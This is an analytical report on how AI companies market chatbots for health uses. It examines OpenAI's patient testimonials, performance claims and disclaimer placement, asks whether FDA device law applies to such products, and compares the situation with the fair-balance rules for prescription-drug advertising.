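# Should health claims in AI product marketing face fair-balance rules?

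## How AI products are marketed for health, and who polices the claims

Health is among the subjects people raise most often with chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The companies promote the chatbots for this use with patient stories, comparisons with doctors and features that read a user's medical records. They also state that the products do not diagnose or treat illness or replace a doctor. In the United States, companies that advertise prescription drugs must present risks and benefits with comparable prominence, a requirement that regulators call fair balance, but no such requirement applies to chatbots.

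One of the strongest patient stories is OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026), published in February on OpenAI Academy, the company's site of lessons and user stories. In early 2024, Lauren Bannon, who runs a marketing business, began waking with fingers that would not bend. A specialist diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis. Months later, when she also had severe stomach pain, Bannon typed her symptoms and blood results into ChatGPT and asked what mimics rheumatoid arthritis. It suggested Hashimoto's disease, an autoimmune condition of the thyroid, and told her to ask for a thyroid antibody test. Her doctor resisted because her other thyroid results were normal, but she insisted. Her antibody level was roughly six times normal, which led her to an endocrinologist. A neck scan revealed two lumps, and a biopsy confirmed cancer, which is why Bannon says of ChatGPT, "It really saved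 my life."

OpenAI's summary credits Bannon with using the tool to "uncover thyroid cancer," but according to the article, ChatGPT suggested Hashimoto's, and the scan and biopsy found the cancer. Bannon believes the cancer would otherwise have spread, but no doctor in the article confirms this. OpenAI includes no warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes or that it is not for diagnosis. The only legal text is links to the terms of use and privacy choices. The article also omits how often suggestions like this one turn out to be right, and what happens to people who press for tests that find nothing. A reasonable reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT catches illnesses that doctors miss, though the article never states this. Regulators call such a message an implied claim.

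The potential audience is very large. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published in January, reported that more than 40 million people a day bring health care questions to ChatGPT, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users do so each week. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), from the same month, put the weekly figure at 230 million, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) raised it to more than 300 million in July. These are the company's own counts and include questions about insurance and exercise, so they do not show how many people ask for something close to a diagnosis. Microsoft counts questions instead of people, and *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) reported over 50 million a day across its consumer products. OpenAI supplies most of the examples below, and it also leads the market. Among US consumers who use AI for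 health information, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Google's Gemini, according to a January 2026 survey in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*.

Most of this marketing consists of four types of message. A performance claim states how well the product performs a medical task. A patient testimonial is a user's account of their experience with the product. A product name or image can suggest a medical purpose without asserting anything. A disclaimer, such as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment," denies or limits a claim.

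### Patient testimonials

The Bannon article is part of OpenAI's *Healthcare*, an online collection that links to about a dozen stories about patients and their relatives, plus one about a puppy with parvovirus. None of the summaries mentions an error by ChatGPT. In one story, Julian Millikan had worsening leg pain and struggled to breathe. His wife entered the symptoms into ChatGPT, which urged him to return to the emergency room immediately, and doctors there found life-threatening clots in his leg and lungs.

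A Florida man alleges the opposite outcome in the same kind of emergency. He sued OpenAI in July 2026, claiming that dangerous advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care for a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs), according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI's collection includes only cases like Millikan's, so readers cannot judge from it how common either outcome is.

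Some people who tell these stories have ties to the company. A cancer patient married to an OpenAI employee spoke on stage when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI's Sam Altman touts benefit of GPT-5 for healthcare*, ChatGPT had explained her biopsy results in plain language and helped her decide whether to have radiation when her doctors disagreed. Helping a patient choose a treatment goes further than suggesting a blood test. The article describes her only as a cancer patient, so its readers would not have learned of her tie to OpenAI.

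Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, described her own breast cancer treatment in OpenAI's *Using AI to Navigate Health* (2026), a recorded company event. The audience knew her job, and she said that she was speaking as a patient and always checked what ChatGPT told her with her clinicians. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* introduced Ayrin Santoso as a tax professional in San Francisco, without mentioning that Santoso works for OpenAI. Santoso's mother, in Indonesia, had suddenly lost vision. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, and the mother went to the hospital. OpenAI mentions Santoso's employment only in the Academy collection. Endorsement law treats employment as a material connection, a tie that could affect how much weight the audience gives the account.

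The most elaborate testimonial is OpenAI's *How Sid Sijbrandij used ChatGPT to move faster than cancer* (August 2026). Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab, had run out of standard treatments when his cancer returned. He and a small team, including a geneticist, gathered monthly blood tests, tumor sequencing and results from testing drugs on his cultured cells. ChatGPT wrote code to merge the data, summarized each month's changes and proposed hypotheses, which experts then reviewed. After targeted radioactive treatment and surgery, Sijbrandij reported no evidence of disease. OpenAI calls this "a process that ultimately saved his life."

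Late in the article, OpenAI concedes that his system "may be beyond what most patients can assemble." Of all these stories, this one comes closest to addressing typicality, which is whether consumers can generally expect the result a testimonial describes. But the concession is only about whether other patients could build such a system. It doesn't address whether a patient with the same money, team and data would have survived, or how much, if anything, ChatGPT contributed to the outcome alongside the radiation, surgery and specialists.

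Testimonials can also make modest claims. The July page for Health in ChatGPT, the feature that connects medical records to the chatbot, quotes Blake, an early user and technical program manager, who says ChatGPT arranged scattered records into a timeline, explained the terms and produced summaries to share with a physical therapist. The story doesn't involve a life-threatening situation, and it describes a benefit that OpenAI openly says the product is meant to provide.

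### Performance claims, names and images

OpenAI's performance claims have grown bolder within a year. In August 2025, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called the model the company's best yet for health questions. It cited HealthBench, a test built by OpenAI in which graders score answers against criteria written by physicians. By June 2026, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) was comparing OpenAI's models with doctors. The company asked physicians to answer representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, other physicians rated the newest model's answers higher than the human ones.

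That is evidence about the quality of written answers, but it does not measure whether people who read them go on to make better decisions. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that the share of health responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The text does not give the starting rate, so a reader cannot tell how many faulty answers remain.

In July, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health product, made the claim more bluntly, telling reporters that the models now reason at levels "better than clinician level," according to The Verge's *OpenAI is making big claims as it rolls out ChatGPT Health*. Asked to elaborate, Karan Singhal, the company's health lead, said he would "temper" that, though individual studies pointed that way. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants your medical records* put Alexander's phrase in the headline and Singhal's qualification in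 the body, so anyone who read only the headline saw the claim without the qualification.

Alexander also said at that briefing that the latest models send people to emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid needless escalation 99% of the time, as Fierce Healthcare reported. Those results come from the company's evaluations. Even if they hold in ordinary use, a 1% miss rate would affect 3,000 people a week if one in a thousand of the 300 million weekly askers had a true emergency.

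Microsoft's March 2026 announcement of Copilot Health has a section headed "Towards Medical Superintelligence." Gross and colleagues use the term to mean an AI with the breadth of a general physician and the depth of a specialist. They present it as a goal and promise clinical evaluation before any new feature reaches users. In October 2024, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, invited users of the social network X to submit X-rays and MRI scans to Grok, which he said was already quite accurate.

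Anthropic has been more restrained. Its January 2026 launch described functions: the company said Claude can summarize a medical history, explain test results and prepare questions for an appointment (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Some of the boldest praise for Google comes from outside the company. The physician Robert Wachter wrote in *ChatGPT Health* that Google's patient-facing system, AMIE, had outperformed human clinicians across a variety of cases.

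OpenAI and Microsoft also advertise the doctors behind their products. OpenAI cites more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, and Gross and colleagues cite a panel of over 230. Such numbers lend a product medical authority, but they reflect how it was built and don't measure how often its answers are right.

Product names also link general-purpose chatbots to medicine, as in "ChatGPT Health," "Copilot Health" and "Claude for Healthcare." Torch, a start-up that OpenAI bought in January 2026, called its product a "medical memory for AI." Images can strengthen the link further. The January screenshot of ChatGPT Health shows a question about how the user is feeling, much like one a doctor might ask at the start of a visit. The Academy collection promotes Probably Genetic, a company that combines genetic testing with an AI symptom questionnaire, under a title that includes the phrase "a diagnosis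 in weeks."

### Disclaimers and where they stand

The companies' statements of limits vary in wording and, more noticeably, in position.

| Page | Disclaimer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 launch, August 2025 | Does not replace a medical professional | End of the paragraph on health |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Health launch, January 2026 | Supports and does not replace care; not intended for diagnosis or treatment | First headed section |
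| OpenAI, Bannon article, February 2026 | None | – |
| Gross and colleagues, Copilot Health launch, March 2026 | Not intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease; no substitute for professional advice | Last line of the announcement |
| OpenAI, comparison with physicians, June 2026 | None | – |
| OpenAI, Health in ChatGPT launch, July 2026 | Supports and does not replace care; can still make mistakes | Third paragraph for the first part; midway down, after the testimonial, for the second |
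| OpenAI, Sijbrandij article, August 2026 | None | – |

OpenAI puts disclaimers on its product launches but not on the pages with its strongest medical messages, namely the two life-saving stories and the comparison with physicians. Someone who reaches the Bannon article through a search or a shared link may never see the disclaimers on the launch page. The July launch page also omits the sentence about diagnosis and treatment that OpenAI used in January, although Fierce Healthcare noted that executives said the same thing to reporters.

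Microsoft also varies where it places its disclaimer. In its launch announcement, it says early on that Copilot Health does not replace a doctor, but puts the formal disclaimer in the last line. On its help page, *About Copilot Health*, nearly the same words appear near the top under the label "Important." Anthropic warns that Claude can make mistakes and should not substitute for qualified medical advice, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

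A disclaimer is also different from a risk statement, which describes what can go wrong and, where known, how often. "Not intended for diagnosis" gives users no information about missed emergencies or false alarms. "Can still make mistakes" is closer to a risk statement, but neither of OpenAI's two launch pages for the health feature includes an error rate.

### What the FDA and the FTC police

Two federal agencies share oversight of these claims. One, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), regulates drugs and medical devices. It reviews many of them before sale, controls their labeling and polices prescription-drug advertising, where it enforces fair balance. Software falls under its authority only if it counts as a medical device, which depends on its intended use, the purpose its maker objectively gives it. A sentence such as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" therefore serves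 a legal purpose as well as informing users. Even if software counts as a device, the drug-advertising rule would not automatically apply, because among devices the FDA polices advertising only for "restricted" ones, which companies may sell only under conditions such as a prescription. OpenAI has asked for clearer device rules, arguing in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* that the FDA's practice of evaluating devices disease by disease could lead it to demand data on every potential disease, which the company called neither feasible nor necessary.

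The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising of most other products. Under a 1971 agreement between the two agencies, it also takes the lead on advertisements for over-the-counter drugs and most devices. The FTC brings cases after claims have reached the public and does not approve advertisements in advance. It judges an advertisement by its overall message, or "net impression", and expects the advertiser to have adequate evidence before making a claim. Advertisers are also responsible for what their testimonials imply. These rules apply by default to chatbots sold for general use. They forbid misleading advertising, which can include leaving out a risk, but they impose no general duty to disclose risks whenever an advertisement mentions benefits.

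So OpenAI may publish Bannon's story without mentioning that its chatbot can make mistakes, provided that the net impression is not deceptive and the company can support what the story implies. A drug company could not promote a prescription drug with a patient's story that left out the drug's risks. Should companies that market chatbots for health also have to present limits and risks alongside the benefits?

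## When marketing turns software into a medical product

The FDA's authority over a chatbot depends on the chatbot's intended use, so patient stories, executives' remarks and disclaimers could be legal evidence of that use as well as marketing.

### How the law defines intended use

Congress defined "device" in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. As it appears in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the definition covers any instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions," or meant to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. It also covers articles meant to affect the body's structure or function. Because the definition says "for use in," a product can qualify without delivering a diagnosis. For example, the FDA regulates blood pressure cuffs as devices even though they give only a number.

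In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software functions from the definition of a medical device. Because the exclusions apply to individual functions, one feature of a chatbot can be a device even if its other features are not.

An FDA rule, 21 CFR 801.4, sets out which evidence of intent counts. The current text, in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines intended use by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. The FDA can infer that intent from what the company and its representatives say, how they design the product, and the circumstances in which they distribute it, without having to discover what executives privately wanted. Advertising and spoken statements both count, so a launch page or a remark at a press briefing can be evidence. A disclaimer is evidence too, but the FDA weighs it against the rest of the evidence.

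The FDA added the word "design" to its rule on intended use in 2021. The law firm Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021) reports that the agency said the addition reflected its longstanding policy.

More contentiously, the FDA may consider a company's knowledge that customers use its product for a purpose the company neither labels nor advertises. The earlier version of the rule contained a similar provision, which the agency proposed to change in 2015, according to the National Law Review. Under the current version, the FDA will not infer a new intended use solely from a company's knowledge that health care providers use its device for that purpose. But this limit applies only to devices that the FDA has already authorized or exempted from premarket notification, so it would not help a company if patients used its unauthorized chatbot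 to diagnose themselves.

### Wellness, information and diagnosis

Companies can describe health software in three ways that sound alike but have different legal consequences. A wellness claim is about healthy living, as in "track your sleep." An information claim is that the software will teach the user something, as in "learn what a thyroid antibody test measures." A diagnostic or treatment claim is that the software will find or treat an illness, as in "find out what is causing your fatigue."

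Wellness claims have the clearest exemption. Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, provided that its purpose is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA goes further in its wellness guidance, revised on January 6, 2026, which says the agency does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products, even if they are technically devices. Under this policy, companies can mention a chronic disease only to claim that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it, and only if medical opinion generally accepts the link. An app can therefore coach relaxation as part of living well with migraine, but a claim that it treats an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy.

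The FDA's 2026 revision extended the policy to noninvasive sensors that estimate measures such as blood pressure, as long as the company intends them only for wellness. It also lists features that disqualify a product, including references to specific diseases, treatment guidance, and claims of clinical equivalence or "medical or clinical grade" in the labeling, advertising or user interface. A product may suggest that a professional's evaluation could help, but it may not name a disease or call the user's reading abnormal.

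ChatGPT named Hashimoto's disease to Bannon, so it would fail that test. It is less clear how far the list applies to chatbots. The FDA seems to have written it with sensors in mind, since elsewhere in the guidance it allows references to migraine and diabetes. Software that falls outside the wellness policy loses the exemption, but it is a device only if it meets the definition of one.

Software that helps clinicians make decisions has a separate exemption. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a function must meet four conditions:

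1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, lab results or published studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

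The January 2026 revision eased the third condition. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency revised both guidances without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) described as unusual for changes of this size. Still, the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concluded that the decision-support revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

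A chatbot for patients fails the third condition, which requires a professional user. The FDA says software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets "the definition of a device." One of its examples is an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose. The first condition also rules out software that analyzes scans, even for doctors, which makes Elon Musk's invitation to submit X-rays and MRI scans to Grok one of the legally riskier statements in AI marketing.

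The FDA's position is hardest to pin down on information claims. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, said companies can offer software that is "simply providing information" without FDA regulation unless they claim it is medical grade, according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. He also promised to "get out of the way" of consumer-grade products, as the regulatory affairs society RAPS reported in *Makary's priorities*.

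Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to ask for a thyroid antibody test. Makary would probably call that information, but under the guidance's wording it is a recommendation to a patient. The FDA still has some room, because it says in the guidance that it will follow its existing policies on patient software, under which it chooses not to enforce the rules for some functions. Makary's remarks suggest which cases the agency would have brought at the time, but they did not change the law. By August 2026 the agency had an acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, according to an FDA press release (2026).

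### Warning letters

The FDA has sent warning letters to several smaller companies over how they marketed health software. In such a letter, the agency explains its view of the law and threatens further action, but the letter is not a court ruling.

AI claims were central to the FDA's August 21 letter *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 707021* (2025). SeniorLife had registered its app as equipment for measuring exercise, but on its website it promoted "AI Agents for mobility and cognitive health," a five-minute gaze test to "detect early signs of Alzheimer's" and movement tests that give "a quick pre-diagnosis." The FDA quoted these statements as evidence that the company intended the app to screen for and diagnose disease, a use that required a submission to the agency before sale. SeniorLife had also falsely advertised the app as "FDA Approved."

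The law firm AGG's *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?* concludes from the case that words such as "detect," "predict" or "screen" can bring a wellness product under device law, whether or not the company meant them to. The FDA's letter only partly supports this. The FDA relied heavily on the company's wording, but SeniorLife's app also ran tests for signs of disease, so the marketing described a diagnostic function the app actually had. AGG also treats the app as cleared by the FDA for a narrower purpose, whereas the FDA complained that SeniorLife had never notified it before selling the app.

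Exer Labs is a better example of a company whose claims went beyond its clearance. In February 2025 the FDA warned the company about an AI app that the agency had cleared for a more limited use. Exer Labs was advertising the app to "screen and treat Parkinson's, TB, Cerebral Palsy and more," according to Citeline's *AI-Based Screening Tool For Musculoskeletal Issues Gets US FDA Warning Letter*.

The warning letter most relevant to ChatGPT went to a company that had used a disclaimer. WHOOP, which makes wearable devices, sold a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The company stated in bold that the feature "is not a medical device and cannot diagnose or manage medical conditions," according to *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*, by the consultancy The FDA Group. WHOOP also told the FDA that the feature fell under the healthy-lifestyle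 exemption. The FDA disagreed in its warning letter of July 14, 2025 (*WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*).

The FDA's main reason was what the feature did. The agency wrote that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and WHOOP displayed the result on a green, yellow and orange gauge. The FDA also pointed to the company's wording, including its promise of "medical-grade" insights and its remark that higher blood pressure may indicate poor sleep. The agency found that WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh the design, and it cited some people's use of the feature to monitor their hypertension as evidence that the disclaimers were ineffective.

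The FDA also disagreed that the feature was low risk. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension and delay treatment. A chatbot that tells a sick person not to worry poses much the same danger.

Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called this an aggressive approach to a wellness product, and the FDA later softened its position. The agency closed the case in June 2026 with a short letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), stating that it did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature. It cited WHOOP's changes to the product and labeling, along with the new wellness guidance. The agency did not say that the modified feature was no longer a device, and it did not withdraw its view of the disclaimers. Other companies could reasonably conclude that the FDA had become less willing to enforce the law, even though the definition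 of a device had not changed.

### The argument that ChatGPT Health is a device

Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, applied the definition to OpenAI's product in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any product that meets the statutory definition is a device, whatever its maker calls it.
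2. One function intended for diagnosis or prevention is enough, even if another function supports a healthy lifestyle.
3. The FDA may infer intent from any relevant source, including design and known use, so OpenAI's disclaimer does not settle the matter.
4. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health, and people will use ChatGPT Health to avoid seeing a doctor about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish.
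5. ChatGPT Health has no safeguards to prevent this, and leaving them out is a design choice.
6. Therefore, the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosis, and the FDA should be obligated to act.

The first three premises are sound, although under the second, the FDA might regulate only the chatbot's diagnostic function. The WHOOP letter supports the third well because in it the agency set aside a more explicit disclaimer than OpenAI's.

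The fourth is plausible, but many health questions have nothing to do with diagnosis. OpenAI's patient stories are better evidence. The company showed, by publishing Bannon's account, that it knows people use ChatGPT to work out what is wrong with them, and it promoted that use.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth premise, which is the weakest. A search engine also lets people look up a lingering cough. If the absence of safeguards were enough to show intent, almost any general source of medical information would be a device. Martin and Peile point out that ChatGPT Health, unlike earlier resources such as WebMD, tailors its answers to the user's own records. That difference is relevant, but it concerns what OpenAI built, and it would support their conclusion without any appeal to missing safeguards.

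At the January launch, OpenAI also said that physicians had helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician." Ashley Alexander later claimed that the models almost always send people to emergency care when they should. OpenAI has evidently designed its models to judge how serious a user's problem might be, which resembles WHOOP's colored gauge much more than a missing safeguard does.

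The conclusion also goes too far. Congress left the FDA free to choose not to enforce the rules for a particular device, as the agency did with WHOOP. Martin and Peile warn that chatbots may miss illnesses and delay treatment. These risks are good reasons for the FDA to use its powers, but they don't help show that ChatGPT Health is a device, because the definition depends on a product's purpose, not its risk.

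OpenAI could reply that foreseeing a use is different from intending it. A maker of kitchen scales, for example, can foresee that some buyers will weigh medicine on them without intending that use. Under the eCFR text, known use may be evidence of intent, but nothing in the text makes it sufficient alone, and the FDA used it only as supporting evidence in the WHOOP case. This is a good reply to the fourth premise, but it is much less convincing from a company that publishes stories about the use it disclaims.

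OpenAI could also point out that the FDA has long left general health information alone. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots didn't fall under the agency's purview. By then, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. One lawyer told the outlet that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space." The FDA's record is strong evidence of how it will probably behave, but weaker evidence of what the law means, especially for a product that interprets a user's own medical records.

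In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency acknowledged that "some or all" health uses of generative AI might fall outside the focus of its oversight, but it did not say which. The FDA says on the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not proposing any change in policy.

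Business groups want a narrow reading of "device." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that the term should not include tools that fall outside the statutory definition. Martin and Peile would agree, so the disagreement is over whether ChatGPT Health falls outside that definition.

### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

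The name "Health" alone is very little evidence that a company intends its product for medical use. The word covers jogging as well as cancer, and the FDA's wellness policy includes products for maintaining "a general state of health." Martin and Peile call the name misleading because OpenAI denies that the product is for diagnosis. They may be right, but a name can mislead customers without showing that the company intends a diagnostic use. The name is somewhat stronger evidence when the product connects to medical records and lab results, as OpenAI's does.

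"Explains your lab results," which is close to how OpenAI describes its product, is a harder case. A chatbot that tells a user what potassium does and that the lab marked her result as high is giving her information, but if it adds that the result and her symptoms together suggest kidney disease, it is interpreting her case. Software for clinicians may do that under the decision-support exemption, but software for patients has no such exemption. The phrase covers both kinds of answer, so the FDA would have to look at what the chatbot actually tells users. Under Makary's approach, the agency would probably leave the claim alone.

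"Spots patterns your doctor missed" is much closer to a diagnostic claim. Doctors read a patient's records largely to find illness, so most people would take the line as a promise to detect illness, even though it names no disease. The FDA treated SeniorLife's similar claim that its app "proactively identifies fall risk" as evidence of a diagnostic purpose. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January, it used a milder phrase, saying the product helps users "understand patterns over time." That phrase makes no comparison to a doctor, so the patterns could be in sleep or exercise.

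The type of data also matters. Under the FDA's guidance, a single blood test result is ordinary medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a "pattern." Software that analyzes those readings falls outside the decision-support exemption even when doctors use it.

Bannon's story, in which ChatGPT suggested both a disease and a test to confirm it, is the strongest evidence of the four. If she had posted it only on her own page, it would have shown how one person used ChatGPT, but OpenAI published it, which makes it part of the company's own promotion. OpenAI could correctly answer that doctors made every diagnosis in the story, but the definition covers products for use *in* diagnosis, and by OpenAI's own account ChatGPT's suggestion led to the tests. The company could also say that a few stories cannot define the purpose of a tool that people use for everything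 from recipes to computer code. Because the law treats each function separately, that argument would protect the recipes and the code but not necessarily the medical answers.

If the FDA accepted this reasoning, OpenAI would probably have to seek authorization for the medical function or change it, but it still wouldn't automatically have to include risks in its advertising. Device law also gives OpenAI a reason to say less about risk. Readers of Bannon's story would benefit from knowing how often ChatGPT misses a cancer, but publishing that figure would be evidence that OpenAI expects people to use ChatGPT to look for cancer. It is legally much safer for OpenAI to say that ChatGPT is "not intended for diagnosis."

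## What fair balance requires of drug advertisements, and how it has been enforced

Drug companies must disclose a prescription drug's risks when they advertise its benefits, while AI companies have a legal reason to say little about what their chatbots might miss. Congress created the disclosure duty in 1962, in section 502(n) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and left the details to regulators. Those details are now in the FDA's *21 CFR Part 202*.

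### What a drug advertisement must contain

Suppose a company sells a migraine pill that can damage the liver. It fills a full-page magazine ad with a photograph of a woman hiking with her children, under the headline "Get your weekends back."

The company must first add a "brief summary" of the pill's side effects, contraindications (the circumstances in which people should not take it) and effectiveness. The summary is often long because it has to disclose each side effect and contraindication in the approved labeling that relates to the advertised use, including warnings and precautions. The company usually can't list three separate blood disorders under one collective term. It also can't suggest a use missing from the labeling, so if the FDA approved the pill only for migraine, the advertisement can't promise relief from tension headaches.

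Even a complete summary is not enough if the company prints it in tiny type under a glowing account of the pill. An advertisement fails the fair-balance test if it describes effectiveness in "greater scope, depth, or detail" than the statute requires without a balancing summary of true information about risks. A company that adds a patient's story and a chart of migraine attacks prevented must therefore also say more about the pill's risks to the liver. Under the rule's safe harbor, an advertisement passes if its risk information is true and "comparable in depth and detail" with its claims.

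The FDA's rule requires advertisements to present risks with prominence and readability "reasonably comparable" with the benefit claims. This is looser than the standard described in 2025 by Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, who wrote that companies must present risks and benefits "with equal prominence and clarity," according to the news site BioSpace. To judge whether the presentation is comparable, the FDA considers typography, layout, contrast, headlines, paragraphing and white space. It also considers whether repeated benefit claims obscure the warnings, and whether each page of a longer advertisement either contains the risks or prominently says where to find them. The FDA lists failures on these points as faults that "may" make an advertisement unlawful, which leaves the agency to judge each case.

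A true statement in one part of an advertisement does not correct a misleading statement in another. If readers would take "Get your weekends back" to mean that the pill stops every attack, the company must qualify that message where it appears. The qualification can be short if the page also points to a fuller one.

This part of the rule might change AI marketing the most. A drug company could not fix a misleading claim with a disclaimer in the last line, where Microsoft put its Copilot Health disclaimer, or on a separate launch page, where OpenAI puts its disclaimers.

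The FDA also lists 20 practices that make a drug advertisement false or misleading. For example, companies may not use misleading headlines or suggest that a study reflects wider experience than it does. They also may not misrepresent a drug's effectiveness by citing studies without disclosing that another treatment may explain the results. OpenAI's article about Sid Sijbrandij has a similar weakness, although it tells a single story rather than citing a study, and it does mention his other treatments.

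The rule does not generally require numbers, which is a large gap. The consumer group Public Citizen complains in its Worst Pills, Best Pills newsletter article *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs* that companies need not say how much a drug helps. Companies also don't have to state in the brief summary how often each side effect occurs. If Congress copied the rule word for word for chatbots, OpenAI could probably comply by warning that ChatGPT "can miss serious illness," without publishing how often it does.

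Television and radio advertisements follow modified rules. The audio must include the drug's major side effects and contraindications, a disclosure the FDA calls the "major statement." The company must also either include the full brief summary or make "adequate provision" for people to get the approved labeling elsewhere. Companies normally choose the second option, which is why commercials mention a website, a toll-free number or a magazine advertisement and tell viewers to ask their doctor.

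The major statement must also be "clear, conspicuous, and neutral." The FDA set five standards for this:

1. The language is easy for consumers to understand.
2. The audio is at least as understandable as the rest of the advertisement in volume, articulation and pacing.
3. On television, matching text appears on the screen while the announcer speaks.
4. The size, style, contrast and placement of that text make it easy to read.
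5. Nothing else in the sound or pictures is likely to interfere with comprehension.

So the migraine company could not have an announcer race through the liver warning in a murmur.

The FDA does not approve most of these advertisements before they run. It can require prior approval only in rare cases, such as when a company fails to publicize new evidence that its drug may kill or seriously injure people. Companies may choose to ask for the agency's opinion in advance. If an advertisement breaks the fair-balance rule, the law treats the drug itself as "misbranded," and selling a misbranded drug is illegal.

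### Which advertisements and products escape the rule

The migraine page is a product-claim advertisement because it names a drug and says what the drug is for. Tiber Creek Group's *FDA Regulation of Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* (2026) distinguishes this type from reminder advertisements and help-seeking (disease-awareness) advertisements. A company can avoid the brief summary and the fair-balance test by leaving out either the drug's use or its name.

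If the company leaves out the pill's use, the advertisement is a reminder advertisement. It can include the pill's name and ingredients, and perhaps the price and package size, but it can't suggest what the pill does, so there is no benefit claim to balance. The company could lose its exemption even for using the photograph of the hiking woman, if the photograph implied relief from migraine. Companies can't run reminder advertisements, except to give prices, for drugs whose labeling carries a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

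If a drug company leaves out the drug's name, it can describe migraine at length and urge readers to see a doctor. The fair-balance rule does not apply because the page does not advertise any particular drug. The company may still profit, especially if it sells one of the few treatments.

If ChatGPT were a drug, OpenAI's story about Lauren Bannon would not qualify for either exemption, since it names the product and describes what ChatGPT did for a patient. A banner with only the words "ChatGPT Health" would be closer to a reminder ad, although the name suggests a use.

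The rule covers only prescription drugs, for people and animals. The FTC regulates advertising for non-prescription drugs, dietary supplements and most medical devices. A company can therefore advertise an over-the-counter painkiller without listing its side effects, if the omission does not deceive people.

Section 502(r) of the Act imposes a separate duty for "restricted" devices. The FDA may restrict the sale, distribution or use of a device if it could not otherwise be reasonably sure that the device is safe and effective. It does this through a regulation or as a condition of approving a particular device. A prescription requirement alone does not make a device restricted.

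Section 502(r) requires advertisements for restricted devices to briefly state the device's intended uses and the relevant warnings, precautions, side effects and contraindications. Unlike the drug rules, it has no test of whether risks are presented with depth or prominence comparable to benefits. In 2009 the FDA nonetheless issued draft guidance on presenting risks in both drug and device promotion. The FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) cites this guidance, which does not bind companies as a rule does.

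So OpenAI would owe this brief statement of warnings only if the FDA decided that ChatGPT's medical function was a device and then restricted that device. Even then, OpenAI would not face the fair-balance test.

### From doctors to television viewers

The FDA issued its first version of the rule in 1963. It was stricter on prominence than today's version, requiring companies to give risks "the same relative degree of prominence" as effectiveness. The agency added provisions for broadcasting in 1969. Companies began advertising prescription drugs directly to the public in the early 1980s, and in 1985 the FDA confirmed that the existing rules applied to those advertisements.

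Television commercials remained rare because reading out a full brief summary took too long and companies had no clear way to satisfy the alternative. The FDA explained how to satisfy it in draft guidance in 1997 and finalized the guidance in 1999.

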